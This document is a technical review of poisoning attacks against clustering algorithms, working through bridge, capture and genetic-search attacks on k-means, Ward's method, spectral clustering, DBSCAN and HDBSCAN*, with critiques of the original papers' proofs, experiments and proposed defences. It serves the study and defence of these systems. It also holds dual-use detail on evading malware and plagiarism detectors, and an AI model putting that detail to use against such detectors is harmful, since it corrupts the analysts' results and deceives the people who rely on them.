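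K-means may not find the better grouping. If the analyst restarts it from the old centres, 4 and 10, the untouched point at 6 stays in its cluster. That cluster's centre moves to 3, which is still closer to 6 than 10 is, and the algorithm stops at a total of 18. An analyst who restarts from old centres is less exposed to this attack but may keep a grouping that is no longer the best.

Restarting is not a complete defence, though. If the attacker moves the 6 to −1 instead of 10, the centre of its cluster falls to 1.67. The untouched 6 is then 4.33 from that centre and 4 from the other centre, so it switches clusters even after a restart. The altered point stays in its old cluster, a possibility that Chhabra and colleagues also mention.

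#### The theorem about an inexact distance

Another theorem covers an attacker who has only an inexact version of the distance measure, which differs from the true one by at most ζ for any two points. It states that a point that spills over under the inexact measure will also spill over under the true one "under certain conditions", which the paper doesn't specify.

The proof doesn't supply them either. The point y spills over only if its true distance to the gaining centre minus its true distance to the losing centre is negative. Chhabra and colleagues prove only that this difference is greater than −γ − 2ζ, where γ is a sum of distances between various centres, so the difference could still be positive. Their proof uses the fact that y was in the losing cluster before the attack, but not that it switched afterwards. If the bound did prove spill-over, a less accurate measure would make the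 attack more certain to work.

A correct version is possible. Suppose that after the attack, y is closer to the gaining centre than to the losing one by some margin under the inexact measure. If this margin exceeds 2ζ plus the distances between the inexact and true positions of the two centres, y is also closer to the gaining centre under the true measure. But a point that has only just crossed the boundary has a small margin, so the attacker's measure would have to be very accurate.

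### Experiments on k-means and Ward's method

Chhabra and colleagues tested the attack on k-means and on Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering. At each step, Ward's method merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared distance. Merging clusters of a and b points whose centres are d apart adds ab/(a + b) × d², as in the capture formula.

They used four data sets, with two groups from each:

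- UCI Digits, which are 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 16.
- MNIST, which are 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 255. They took 200 images of each digit.
- Wheat Seeds, which has seven measurements of each kernel. They took 70 kernels each of the varieties Rosa and Kama.
- Hand Postures, recorded with markers on a glove. They used the positions of three markers, nine coordinates in all, and 200 samples of each posture.

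The last column of the table shows the share of the data with a lower depth than the altered target.

| Data | Algorithm | Size of losing cluster | Size of gaining cluster | Points that switched | Share with lower depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Digits, 4s to 1s | Ward | 181 | 182 | 24 | 10% |
| UCI Digits, 9s to 8s | Ward | 164 | 190 | 21 | 28.5% |
| MNIST, 4s to 1s | Ward | 192 | 208 | 11 | 49% |
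| MNIST, 3s to 2s | Ward | 176 | 224 | 2 | 82.8% |
| Wheat Seeds, Rosa to Kama | k-means | 79 | 61 | 2 | 28% |
| Hand Postures, Grab to Point1 | k-means | 209 | 191 | 5 | 27% |

The k-means counts include the target itself, so the attack switched the clusters of one untouched wheat kernel and four untouched hand postures. The counts for Ward's method appear to include the target too, since the pictures of switched images show it. Excluding it would leave 23, 20, 10 and 1 untouched images.

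The attack had its largest effect on the small images of 4s and 1s, where it changed about 12 percent of all pairs. It had its smallest effect in the MNIST test with 3s and 2s, where the clean clustering had already put at least 24 images of 3s in the wrong cluster, so one more misplaced image made little difference.

#### Why Ward's method lost more points

Ward's method probably had more points change cluster than k-means because it moves points in groups. It first builds small groups of similar images and never splits them. If altering one image makes a small group merge with the 1s instead of the 4s, the whole group changes cluster. K-means assigns each point separately, so an altered point mainly affects points near the boundary.

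Results from Cinà and colleagues support this explanation. They attacked Ward's method on the same pairs of digits. Like Chhabra and colleagues, they altered one image, but they used a genetic search. On the UCI Digits they ran the attack 20 times at each of three limits on the size of the change. Every run moved exactly 24 images in the test with 4s and 1s, and 21 in the test with 9s and 8s. If images switched one by one, the count would probably vary with the size of the change.

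The count of 2 for the MNIST 3s seems to reflect a weak search more than a robust clustering. With the same limit on the change to any pixel, Cinà and colleagues moved 12 images. For k-means, they matched the counts of 2 and 5 with smaller changes. In the hand-posture data, they typically altered one coordinate by about 5, whereas the original attack altered all nine by up to 20.

#### Missing comparisons

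Chhabra and colleagues report one target for each pair of clusters, with no repeated runs and no comparison with random changes of the same size to the target. In the k-means results, one and four untouched points changed clusters. K-means clusters may differ slightly between runs anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the attack contributed. Without random changes for comparison, the results for Ward's method don't show how much of the damage depends on the careful search.

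### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs to be able to run the clustering algorithm, even though Chhabra and colleagues call the attack black-box. In their complete listing, the attack takes the algorithm as an input and reruns it on the whole data set for every trial change. The attacker therefore needs either a copy of the defender's system or a service that will cluster the data repeatedly.

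In the 2019 paper, Chhabra and colleagues describe such a service. The defender's model is available online, the data are public, and the attacker submits points to find out which clusters they belong to. But if the service assigns new points to fixed clusters, an altered point can't change another point's cluster, so spill-over requires the service to re-cluster the full altered data set on each request and return a label for every point. Cinà and colleagues used 150 such requests for each attack on the digit images.

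The attacker also needs the other points' feature values to choose the target and calculate depths. Someone who uploads a program to a public malware scanner has neither the analysts' feature matrix nor a way to make them recluster the data. Someone who plagiarises an Android app can download the other apps from a public market, but would still need to reproduce the plagiarism detector or find a good substitute for it.

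The 2013 attacker model covers four kinds of knowledge, namely the data, the features, the algorithm and its parameters. This attacker knows the data and features in full, and can run the algorithm without knowing which algorithm or parameters it uses. The inexact distance measure makes little difference in practice. An attacker who can rerun the real system gets results based on the true measure, and Chhabra and colleagues describe no experiment in which they deliberately distorted it.

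### Whether a defender would notice the altered point

Chhabra and colleagues say in their abstract that the altered sample is "not detectable" because it isn't an outlier. The experiments show only that it passes the depth test the attacker used to set the limits, and other tests may catch it.

The simplest test of an altered image is whether its pixel values are possible. Cinà and colleagues found values in their altered images above the maximum, which is 255 in MNIST and 16 in the UCI Digits. A defender could reject such images at once. Most of the effect remained after they clipped the values to the permitted range and ran the clustering again. The number of switched images fell from 24 to 21 for the small 4s and from 11 to 9 for the MNIST 4s, and stayed at 21 for the small 9s.

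The changes were also large enough to be visible to anyone who had kept the original image. In the test with MNIST 4s, the attack altered 152 of the 784 pixels by up to 160 out of 255. In the small image of a 4, it altered 14 of the 64 pixels by up to 12 out of 16.

Measuring depth one feature at a time misses unusual combinations. Suppose two features both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they are almost always nearly equal. A point 1.5 above the mean on one and 1.5 below it on the other has a depth of 0.31 on each feature separately, but about 0.002 with the full covariance matrix. The full matrix is feasible for the wheat and hand-posture data, which have only seven and nine features, but Chhabra and colleagues report the coordinate-wise score for them too.

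In the wheat data, one of the seven features, compactness, is exactly 4π times the area divided by the squared perimeter. According to Cinà and colleagues' comparison, the attack changed all seven features, and nothing in the search preserves this relation. A defender could probably find the altered kernel by recalculating the compactness of every kernel.

With many features, the coordinate-wise test also becomes too lenient. The altered MNIST 4 had a depth of 0.067, so its most unusual pixel was at least 3.7 standard deviations from the average of either cluster. Yet 49 percent of the images had a lower depth. Nearly every image has a few unusual pixels among its 784, so the lowest score is a poor guide to whether the whole image looks normal.

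A defender who calculates depths after the attack also has to use clusters that the attack has already changed. This matters most for the distant points in the capture formula. Once ten slightly scattered points have their own centre, each is close to the middle of their shared cluster and gets a high depth.

A defender could instead test each point's influence by removing it, clustering the rest again and counting how many other points switch clusters. For the small 4s and 1s this would take 363 runs. Removing the altered 4 might return the 23 untouched images to their cluster, but with Ward's method some clean images may have just as much influence. Chhabra and colleagues did not test this defence.

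## Spectral and density-based clustering: when one link is not enough

Single linkage merges two clusters as soon as one chain of short steps connects them. Spectral clustering adds up all the similarity between two groups, so a single link has little effect. DBSCAN follows chains, but only through points that have enough close neighbours. A thin bridge is therefore less effective against both methods, although spectral clustering, like k-means, can use a whole cluster for a few detached points.

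### A bridge in a similarity graph

Spectral clustering looks for a balanced division of the similarity graph with a low normalised cut. The normalised cut is low only if the total similarity between the two sides (the cut) is small and the total similarity of the points on each side (the volume) is large.

Suppose groups A and B have 20 points each, with a similarity of 1 between any two points in the same group and 0 between the groups. An attacker adds a bridge point that has a similarity of 1 to one member of A and one member of B, and 0 to the rest. Each group then has a volume of 20 × 19 + 1 = 381, and the bridge point has a volume of 2.

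| Division | Cut | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| A and the bridge point / B | 1 | 1/383 + 1/381 ≈ 0.005 |
| Bridge point / A and B | 2 | 2/2 + 2/762 ≈ 1.003 |

The division with the lowest cut value keeps A and B apart and puts the bridge point with one of them. Single linkage would put all 41 points in one cluster at any cutoff that includes links with a similarity of 1.

Checking every division of a large graph would take too long, so spectral clustering uses eigenvectors to approximate the best one. Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, explain the connection with the Cheeger inequality:

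h²/2 ≤ λ₂ ≤ 2h

Here λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, and h is the lowest conductance of any division of the graph. The conductance of a division is its cut divided by the smaller of the two volumes. An attacker who creates a cut with very low conductance anywhere in the graph therefore creates a small eigenvalue, whose eigenvector can displace the one that separates the real groups.

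### Two attack points that take up a cluster

The attacker now adds two more points, with a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to everything else. Separating this pair from the rest has a cut value of 0, less than the 0.005 for separating A from B. If the analyst asks for two clusters, the best division isolates the pair and leaves A and B together.

The bridge point matters here because without it, separating A from B would also have a cut value of 0, and the two divisions would tie. Real groups usually have some similarity to each other, so a detached pair may be enough without a bridge. If the analyst asks for ten clusters, the attacker needs nine such pairs to force all the real data into one cluster.

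A single detached point does not work, because its cut equals its volume, so isolating it always gives a normalized cut of at least 1. But some programs include each point's similarity to itself in its volume, and this similarity is 1 under the usual Gaussian formula. The point's volume is then larger than its cut, and one distant point can take up a cluster.

An analyst can easily find and delete a completely detached pair. The attacker can avoid this by giving the pair a weak link to A. In the example, isolating the pair still minimizes the clustering objective if the link's weight is at most about 0.01.

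#### The similarity scale and the neighbour graph

With Gaussian similarities, exp(−d²/2σ²), the scale σ determines how far away the pair must be. In this example, A and B are tight groups of 20 points a distance D apart, and the pair is on the far side of A from B. The table shows how far the pair must be from A before isolating it becomes the best two-way division. The k-means figure comes from the capture formula in the previous section.

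| Method | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Spectral clustering, σ = D/4 | 1.13 D |
| Spectral clustering, σ = D/2 | 1.43 D |
| K-means | 2.35 D |

Spectral clustering resists the bridge but is easier than k-means to capture with distant points, at least in this example. A bridge also makes the capture easier. With σ = D/4, one point halfway between A and B raises the penalty for separating them from 0.0007 to 0.015. The penalty is still small, but the distant pair now has to be only 0.95 D from A.

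A larger σ forces the pair farther out but also makes the real groups look more alike. If σ is too small, points within a real group no longer look similar, and the clean data may break into small pieces.

Many analysts instead link each point to its k nearest neighbours, giving every link a weight of 1 regardless of distance. With k = 5, each point in a distant pair has to link to four real points, so isolating the pair gives a normalised cut of about 0.8. The attacker now needs six points close enough together that each one's five nearest neighbours are the other five. These six points don't have to be far from the real data, as long as none of them is among any real point's five nearest neighbours. If the analyst keeps a link only when each point is among the other's k nearest neighbours, two attack points are again enough.

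### Outliers and dangling sets

Srivastava, Sarkar and Hanasusanto (2019), in *A Robust Spectral Clustering Algorithm for Sub-Gaussian Mixture Models with Outliers*, give an example with 300 clean points in two round clusters, whose centres are 10 apart, and five outliers on the line of points equally far from both centres. K-means and Vempala and Wang's spectral method both merged the real clusters and gave the outliers a cluster of their own. The spectral method projects the points onto a few directions instead of building a graph, so the normalised-cut arithmetic doesn't apply to it directly.

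As a defence, Srivastava and colleagues essentially round the Gaussian similarities before computing eigenvectors. They prove that if outliers are few compared with clean points, the error falls exponentially with the square of the ratio of cluster separation to spread. Rounding alone would not stop the normalised cut from making a detached pair its own cluster, because the pair's weak links to the real data would become exactly 0. Rounding works better if the algorithm takes the largest eigenvalues of the rounded matrix itself, because a group of 20 similar points contributes an eigenvalue of about 20 and a pair contributes only 2.

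Zhang and Rohe study a similar problem in networks, where the links are part of the data. They define a dangling set as g nodes that form a tree and have a single link to the rest of the network. Its conductance is 1/(2g − 1). In a random network with two equal communities, where nodes link with probability p inside a community and q across, each community has a conductance of about q/(p + q). The dangling set is cheaper to cut off when

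g > p/(2q) + 1

If links within communities are ten times as likely as links between them, seven nodes are enough, however large the network is. An attacker whose nodes all link to each other needs only four. Sparse random networks contain many dangling sets even without an attacker, and Zhang and Rohe prove that the expected number of these sets grows in proportion to the network's size.

They also explain why regularisation, an existing remedy, works. It adds a weak link of weight τ/N between every pair of the N nodes, so cutting off a small group no longer has a conductance near zero. In the example with the bridge point and the detached pair, setting τ to the average volume of a point raises the conductance of isolating the pair from 0 to about 0.90. The conductance of separating A from B rises only to about 0.25, so the clustering separates the real groups again. To prevent this, the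 attacker would need a clump about as large as one of the real groups.

Zhang and Rohe compared the two versions on 37 real networks after hiding half the links. Ordinary spectral clustering tended to split off sets of a few hundred nodes or fewer, while the regularised version split off thousands. Some of the small sets had no internal links among the hidden half. The test involved no attackers, but it shows that the ordinary method readily picks out small fringe groups.

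### Guarantees against chosen links and nodes

An attacker can also mislead the normalised version by making part of a cluster denser. Suppose groups A and B each contain 20 points, with a similarity of 0.03 between points in the same group and 0.01 between points in different groups. The attacker raises the similarities among ten members of A to 1.

| Division | Normalised cut before | Normalised cut after |
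|---|---|---|
| A / B | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Ten members of A / everything else | 0.87 | 0.27 |

The ten dense points now have so much volume that separating them from the rest of A is the better split. The unnormalised version divides the cut by the number of points on each side instead of by volume, so this change does not affect it.

Bhaskara, Jha and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Robustness of Spectral Algorithms for Semirandom Stochastic Block Models* that both effects can occur. In one family of random graphs with uneven density inside the communities, the unnormalised method finds the communities exactly, while the normalised one misplaces a constant share of the nodes. They point out that this contradicts the usual advice to normalise. But the unnormalised method can cut off a single point if all its links are weak, because cutting them adds little to the total weight cut.

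These results cover only links inside communities. In *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms*, Ding, Hua and colleagues (2025) let the adversary rewrite every link of a small share η of the nodes, and describe basic spectral methods as brittle under such changes. They instead use sum-of-squares optimisation to search for community labels that satisfy a system of polynomial constraints. The error of their method is close to the lowest possible without an attack, plus a term proportional to η. The best earlier guarantee required an average number of links per node of the order of k¹⁰² for k communities, which is about 5 × 10³⁰ even for two communities and so covered no real network. The new method reduces this requirement to the order of k² log k.

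*Optimal Robust Community Detection* (Hopkins, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives a nearly linear-time algorithm for finding two communities that tolerates a small constant share of corrupted links. That may not protect against a bad node, because one node can add many links. In a network with an average of ten links per node, a node that links to all the others adds about 20 percent to the total.

None of these guarantees applies directly to clustering data points. The proofs assume that at least some of the links are independent random events, but a point close to one member of a tight cluster is close to all of them. This dependence also restricts the attacker, who can choose where to put a point but can't set its similarity to each of the other points separately.

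### What a bridge costs in DBSCAN

Density-based clustering does not fix the number of clusters, so detached points become noise or a small extra cluster without forcing real clusters to merge. To merge real clusters, the attacker has to connect them with a bridge of core points.

Suppose two clusters on a line have edge points at 0 and 4, both already core points in DBSCAN with ε = 1 and minPts = 5. If the attacker adds points at 1, 2 and 3, single linkage with a cutoff of 1 merges the clusters. DBSCAN keeps them apart because each added point has only three points within ε, including itself, so none of them is core.

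Five points are enough if the attacker puts one at 1, three at 2 and one at 3. The point at 1 then has five points within ε: itself, the edge point at 0 and the three at 2. Each point at 2 has all five attack points within ε. The point at 3 also has five, by symmetry with the point at 1.

Four points can never bridge this gap. Any chain across it includes a core point more than ε from both clusters, and all five points in that point's neighbourhood must come from the attacker. The same argument gives the minimum for wider gaps:

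| Gap | Single linkage, cutoff ε | DBSCAN, minPts = 5 | DBSCAN, minPts = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4ε | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 7ε | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| 10ε | 9 | 15 | 60 |

The number of attack points needed grows with minPts but, as in single linkage, not with the size of the clusters. Bridging a narrow gap may take fewer points than one would expect from minPts, because clean points can count as neighbours of the attack points. With minPts = 5, two points at 0.5 and 1.5 bridge a gap of 2 if each has three clean points within ε. Clean noise points inside a gap help the attacker in the same way.

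### Merging clusters of Android apps

Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested a bridge attack on AnDarwin, a tool for finding plagiarised Android apps. Its developers had collected 265,000 apps from 17 Android markets. AnDarwin analyses the structure of each method in an app's code and records which features the app contains. DBSCAN then clusters the apps, treating two as neighbours if their Jaccard similarity is at least a threshold T. Jaccard similarity is the number of features two apps share divided by the number that at least one of them has. A cluster with apps by more than one author suggests plagiarism.

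Merging unrelated clusters therefore produces false accusations. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call this a "confidence attack" because the defender may abandon the tool or waste time on false alarms.

In the chain of added apps, or data mines, between two real apps, each step replaces some of the first app's features with features of the second. Suppose the two apps have equally many features and none in common. If each step replaces a share x of the features, neighbouring apps have a similarity of (1 − x)/(1 + x). Setting this equal to T gives x = (1 − T)/(1 + T), so the number of mines is

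(1 + T)/(1 − T) − 1

This is an upper limit for apps of similar size, because apps that already share features are closer together. If one app is much larger, the attacker first has to enlarge the smaller one, and each mine can be at most 1/T times the size of the one before. With T = 0.8, a tenfold difference in size takes about 11 more mines.

The formula applies when minPts is 2 or 3. For larger odd values, Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, space the mines more closely so that each has enough neighbours on both sides. They replace T in the formula with T′ = T^(2/(minPts − 1)). Rounding up gives:

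| Threshold T | minPts = 3 | minPts = 5 | minPts = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 17 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37 | 75 |

These counts assume that the apps at both ends are already core points. If they aren't, Crussell and Kegelmeyer allow for up to 2 × minPts more mines. An attacker can also use fewer mines than even spacing requires by submitting identical copies at some positions, as in the example on the line. With T = 0.8 and minPts = 5, this reduces the number of mines from 17 to 14.

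#### Results and the proposed defence

Crussell and Kegelmeyer experimented on 273 randomly chosen clusters with 1,394 apps in total. They compared several orders for merging the clusters, such as largest first, most similar first and random. They report that even a few merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. The adjusted Rand index fell much faster than adjusted mutual information.

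The largest attacks used about 1,200 mines, nearly one for every real app. That number would be less than 0.5 percent of AnDarwin's full collection, but merging about a hundred clusters would also matter less in a collection that size.

Crussell and Kegelmeyer checked for bridges that had joined more than the two intended clusters and found none. They attribute this to the sparse features, which leave the clusters far apart. In denser data, they expect accidental mergers to make the attack easier, as seems to have happened in the attack on Malheur.

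As a defence, they trained a classifier to recognise mines from measures of how unusual each point is, then removed the points it flagged and clustered again. The defender gets training examples by deliberately attacking some of the data. Training on as few as five simulated merges led to near-perfect recovery, and the defence worked as long as the defender assumed fewer merges than the attacker had made. It was less stable against large numbers of merges when the attacker started with the clusters that had the most original apps.

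The defender in these tests knew how the attacker chose clusters. Crussell and Kegelmeyer left to future work the more realistic case in which the classifier is trained on one merging order and used against another. An attacker who knows about the classifier could also change the mines, for example by using clumps of copies instead of an even chain.

### HDBSCAN* and the return to single linkage

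HDBSCAN* removes the need to choose ε. It first finds each point's core distance, which is the smallest radius that contains minPts points, itself included. It then replaces the distance between two points with their mutual reachability distance:

d_m(x, y) = max{core(x), core(y), d(x, y)}

A point in a sparse region has a large core distance, so it is far from every other point by this measure. HDBSCAN* builds a dendrogram by running single linkage on these distances. Cutting the dendrogram at height ε gives the clusters of DBSCAN*, a version of DBSCAN that treats border points as noise. *Geometric reconstructions of density based clusterings* (2022) describes these clusters as the connected parts of a weighted graph after deleting every edge longer than ε.

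With minPts = 1, every core distance is 0 and d_m is the ordinary distance, so the tree is the single-linkage tree. The same is true for minPts = 2, because a point's nearest neighbour is never farther away than any other point. The density requirement therefore protects against bridges only when minPts is at least 3. Beer and colleagues (2023) found in tests that a closely related density-based distance was more robust to chaining than the distance underlying single linkage.

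HDBSCAN* then ignores groups in the tree below a minimum size and selects the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total stability. A point that joins its cluster at height h contributes 1/h − 1/H to the cluster's stability, where H is the height at which the cluster merges with another.

For example, suppose A and B have 20 points each, all points join their own cluster at height 0.5, and the gap between A and B is 4. A third cluster joins them at height 10. The table shows what happens with minPts of 1 or 2 as the attacker adds evenly spaced points. It omits the small contribution of the attack points.

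| Attack points | Height at which A and B merge | Stability of A and B apart | Stability of A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 70 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 40 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 30 | 46 |

Four bridge points are enough to make HDBSCAN* return A and B as one cluster, even though the steps in the bridge are 60 percent longer than the links inside the clusters. An attacker would need six points against single linkage with a fixed cutoff of 0.6. HDBSCAN*'s automatic choice of clusters can therefore help an attacker, because a bridge doesn't have to be as dense as the clusters it joins.

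With minPts = 5, the middle points of the same four-point bridge have a core distance of 1.6, so A and B merge at that height instead of 0.8. If every clean point has at least four others within 0.5, the heights inside the clusters don't change. The stability is then 55 with A and B apart and 21 with them together, so they stay separate. To merge them, the attacker would have to thicken the bridge, as in DBSCAN, or move existing data points, as Villani and colleagues do in the search attack covered in the next section.

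## Finding poison by search when the algorithm is unknown

Crussell and Kegelmeyer could calculate where to put their data mines because they knew how DBSCAN joins clusters. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can still change some points, look at the new clusters and keep the changes that do the most damage.

Gradients measure how an output responds to a small change in each input. Attacks on neural networks usually use them to speed up such a search, but they don't help against clustering, because cluster labels change abruptly. Suppose clusters A and B have 50 points each, their facing edges are at 0 and 1 on a line, and single linkage uses a cutoff of 0.55. The attacker takes one of several points at the edge of A and slides it towards B. The table shows the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the clusters before and after the move.

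| New position of the point | Result | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Nothing changes | 1 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | A and B merge | 0 |
| Above 0.55 | The moved point joins B | 0.93 |

The score is flat except at two jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it to decide which way to move the point.

### How the genetic search works

A genetic algorithm needs only a score for each candidate solution. It keeps a population of candidates, combines good ones and adds random changes. Cinà and colleagues used this approach in 2020, and Villani and colleagues adapted it for their faster attack, Sonic. They write the attacker's problem as

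minimise φ(C(D), C(D_c ∪ D_p^ε)) + λ‖ε‖₀ subject to ‖ε‖_∞ ≤ δ

D is the clean data set and C is the clustering algorithm. D_p contains the points the attacker controls, and D_c contains the rest. The table ε lists the change to every feature of every controlled point, and D_p^ε is the set of controlled points after those changes. The function φ measures how similar two clusterings are, so a lower value means more damage. Villani and colleagues use AMI for φ.

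The other two parts keep the changes inconspicuous. ‖ε‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in the table, so the second term penalises the attacker for altering many features. ‖ε‖_∞ is the largest single change, which may not exceed δ.

The search starts with no changes and clusters the clean data for reference. It then repeats these steps:

1. Apply the current changes to the controlled points, cluster the data and calculate the score.
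2. Add the candidate to the population, and drop the worst candidates if the population is too large.
3. Choose an earlier candidate at random, favouring those with low scores.
4. Swap some entries at random between this candidate and the current one (crossover).
5. Move some points towards the nearest point of the cluster that the attacker wants to merge with theirs (mutation), and reset some changes to zero.

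In step 3, the probability of choosing a candidate with score Θ is proportional to exp(−Θ). If scores range from 0 to 1, the best candidate is only about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the worst. The search must therefore improve its solutions mostly by dropping bad candidates in step 2.

Villani and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 0.1. If this multiplies the raw count of altered entries, the penalty for ten alterations equals the largest possible fall in AMI, so a candidate with that many could never score better than leaving the data unchanged. But 40 digit images contain 31,360 pixels in total, and it is hard to see how changing nine of them could produce the damage in the experiments. The software probably rescales the count, although the paper doesn't mention it.

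### The attack of 2020 and its convergence proof

Cinà and colleagues posted their attack in September 2020 and later published it in *Pattern Recognition*. The attack needs only the labels that the unknown algorithm returns. It can alter many points at once, unlike the single-point search by Chhabra and colleagues.

Cinà and colleagues report matching or beating the earlier attack. They also found that their altered samples misled classifiers, including support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. This is plausible, because an image altered enough to join another cluster will often be similar enough to that group to mislead a classifier too. But the finding covers only the altered images, and doesn't show that the poison would make a classifier mislabel untouched ones.

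The attack comes with a proof that the search converges. Such proofs rely on the search always keeping the best candidate it has found and having a nonzero probability of reaching any permitted set of changes from any other. A search with both properties is certain to find the best set if it runs forever.

The proof gives no useful limit on how long the search takes to find the best solution. If each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, 110 trials have about a one-in-9,000 chance. A defender who runs the attack and sees little damage therefore cannot conclude that the clustering is robust. The guarantee is also weaker for algorithms such as k-means with random starting centres, because the same altered data can get different scores on different runs.

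Villani and colleagues instead checked convergence by plotting the best score after each step. They report that every configuration converged within about 110 steps, but they stopped the runs after 110 steps. A flat curve may mean that the search has found the best solution or that it is stuck.

### Sonic and its surrogate

The 2020 attack is slow mainly because it clusters the whole data set again for every candidate. Villani and colleagues avoid this by preparing the attack on a surrogate, a faster algorithm, before using it against the real target.

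Each new clustering mostly repeats earlier work, because the distance between two points stays the same unless the attacker alters one of them. With 4,000 points there are about 8 million pairs. If the attacker alters 40 points, about 2 percent of the pairs involve an altered point. If the attacker alters 400, the share rises to 19 percent.

HDBSCAN*, the main target, can't take advantage of this because it has to start again whenever the data change. Sonic uses FISHDBC, an approximate version that can add new points to an existing clustering. The search clusters the untouched points once and saves the result. For each candidate, it adds the altered points to a copy of the saved state, so that altered points from earlier candidates don't accumulate. The 2024 preprint by Villani and colleagues includes this step in its pseudocode, while the 2026 version mentions it only in the text.

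#### How FISHDBC adds a point

HDBSCAN* builds a minimum spanning tree from distances that take density into account. Dell'Amico (2019), in *FISHDBC*, describes how to keep an approximate version of this tree up to date:

1. A layered index helps find the new point's neighbours. The bottom layer contains all points, and each higher layer contains only a small fraction of the layer below. The search starts at the top, moves towards the new point and continues in the next layer down.
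2. FISHDBC saves every distance that this search calculates, even if the two points turn out not to be neighbours.
3. Each saved distance becomes a possible edge of the tree.
4. FISHDBC combines these edges with the current tree and calculates a new minimum spanning tree from them.

FISHDBC never computes the distances between most pairs of points. Dell'Amico proves that its result is the one HDBSCAN* would give if those distances were infinite. A parameter called ef controls how thorough the neighbour search is. Dell'Amico recommends values from 20 to 50, and Villani and colleagues mostly used 50.

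By this theorem, any merger an attacker finds on the surrogate will also occur on two of the targets. Skipping distances can make points look farther apart than they are, but never closer. So if FISHDBC joins two points at a fixed cutoff, exact single linkage will also join them at that cutoff, as will DBSCAN* with the same minPts. The guarantee does not extend to HDBSCAN*, because it chooses its clusters by comparing their stability.

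#### What Sonic's attacker knows

Villani and colleagues call Sonic a genetic black-box attack, but they assume that the attacker knows the internals of the target algorithm and uses that knowledge to choose and configure a suitable surrogate. "Black-box" describes only the search, which uses nothing but the labels that the surrogate returns. Cinà and colleagues don't assume that the attacker knows the target's internals, but their attacker has to query the target for every candidate.

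Sonic's attacker can prepare the poison without querying the target, but needs all the untouched data to build the saved clustering.

### Speed and damage

Villani and colleagues tested Sonic on four data sets:

- MNIST images of the digits 0 and 4
- FashionMNIST images of dresses and ankle boots
- CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and frogs, which a pretrained neural network first converted into features
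- about 2,300 messages from the 20 Newsgroups collection on four topics, converted into 150 features each

In each image test, the attacker moved points from one group towards the other. The researchers chose pairs of groups that the algorithms separated well and kept the 2,000 images closest to the centre of each group. Keeping only these images makes the groups harder to merge, because it removes unusual images that might already lie between them. In the newsgroup test, the attacker moved messages about baseball towards those about Christianity and did not change the messages about space and computing.

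Sonic was faster than a version of the 2020 attack that runs HDBSCAN* from scratch for each candidate. On MNIST, it was on average 27 times as fast when the attacker altered 1 percent of the images, and 8 to 10 times as fast at 10 percent. On CIFAR-10, it was 84 times as fast at 1 percent and 22 times as fast at 10 percent. The advantage shrinks as the attacker alters more points because Sonic has to add all of them again for each candidate.

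Sonic had no advantage on artificial data with fewer than about 200 features or 500 samples. The largest of these scaling tests had 5,000 samples, although Dell'Amico had run FISHDBC on millions of items. An attacker might also get part of the gain without an approximate surrogate, by storing the distances between untouched points and reusing them in an exact clustering. The slower attack in this comparison did not do this.

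The approximation made the attack only slightly less damaging. Villani and colleagues varied the number of altered points and the size limit δ, testing 240 combinations on each of three data sets and 81 on CIFAR-10. Sonic and the slower attack followed almost the same trend on all four data sets, and raising ef brought them closer together.

On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the size of the change mattered more than the number of altered points. Villani and colleagues conclude from this that the attacker should make less visible changes to more points, but the result suggests the opposite. On the newsgroup messages, altering more points and making larger changes were roughly interchangeable.

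### Transfer to other clustering algorithms

An attack transfers if poison prepared against one algorithm also works against another. Villani and colleagues configured FISHDBC to imitate HDBSCAN*, DBSCAN* or single linkage, then ran six algorithms on the altered data. They describe this as the first study of transfer between clustering algorithms.

They label both of their results tables 20 Newsgroups, although their text says that one covers MNIST. The first is probably the MNIST table, because it includes an AMI of 0.00 for HDBSCAN*. That score fits a merger of the only two groups in the data, whereas merging two of four equal newsgroup topics would leave an AMI of about 0.75.

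The table below uses this interpretation. The first number in each cell is the AMI after an attack prepared on the imitation of HDBSCAN*. The second is the AMI after the slower attack, which appears to have run directly on the algorithm in that row. A lower AMI means more damage. The small attacks altered 1 percent of the digits or 5 percent of the messages, with δ = 0.2. The large attacks altered 10 percent, with δ = 0.5.

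| Target | MNIST, small | MNIST, large | Newsgroups, small | Newsgroups, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| DBSCAN* | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.22 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.22 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
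| Ward's method | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.58 |

The poison worked well on algorithms that follow chains of close points. It had much less effect on complete linkage and Ward's method, and on average linkage when clustering the digits. On the newsgroup messages, the transferred poison barely affected Ward's method, but the direct attack harmed it much more. Ward's method therefore seemed robust there partly because the poison transferred poorly, and a defender who tested it only with Sonic would overestimate its robustness.

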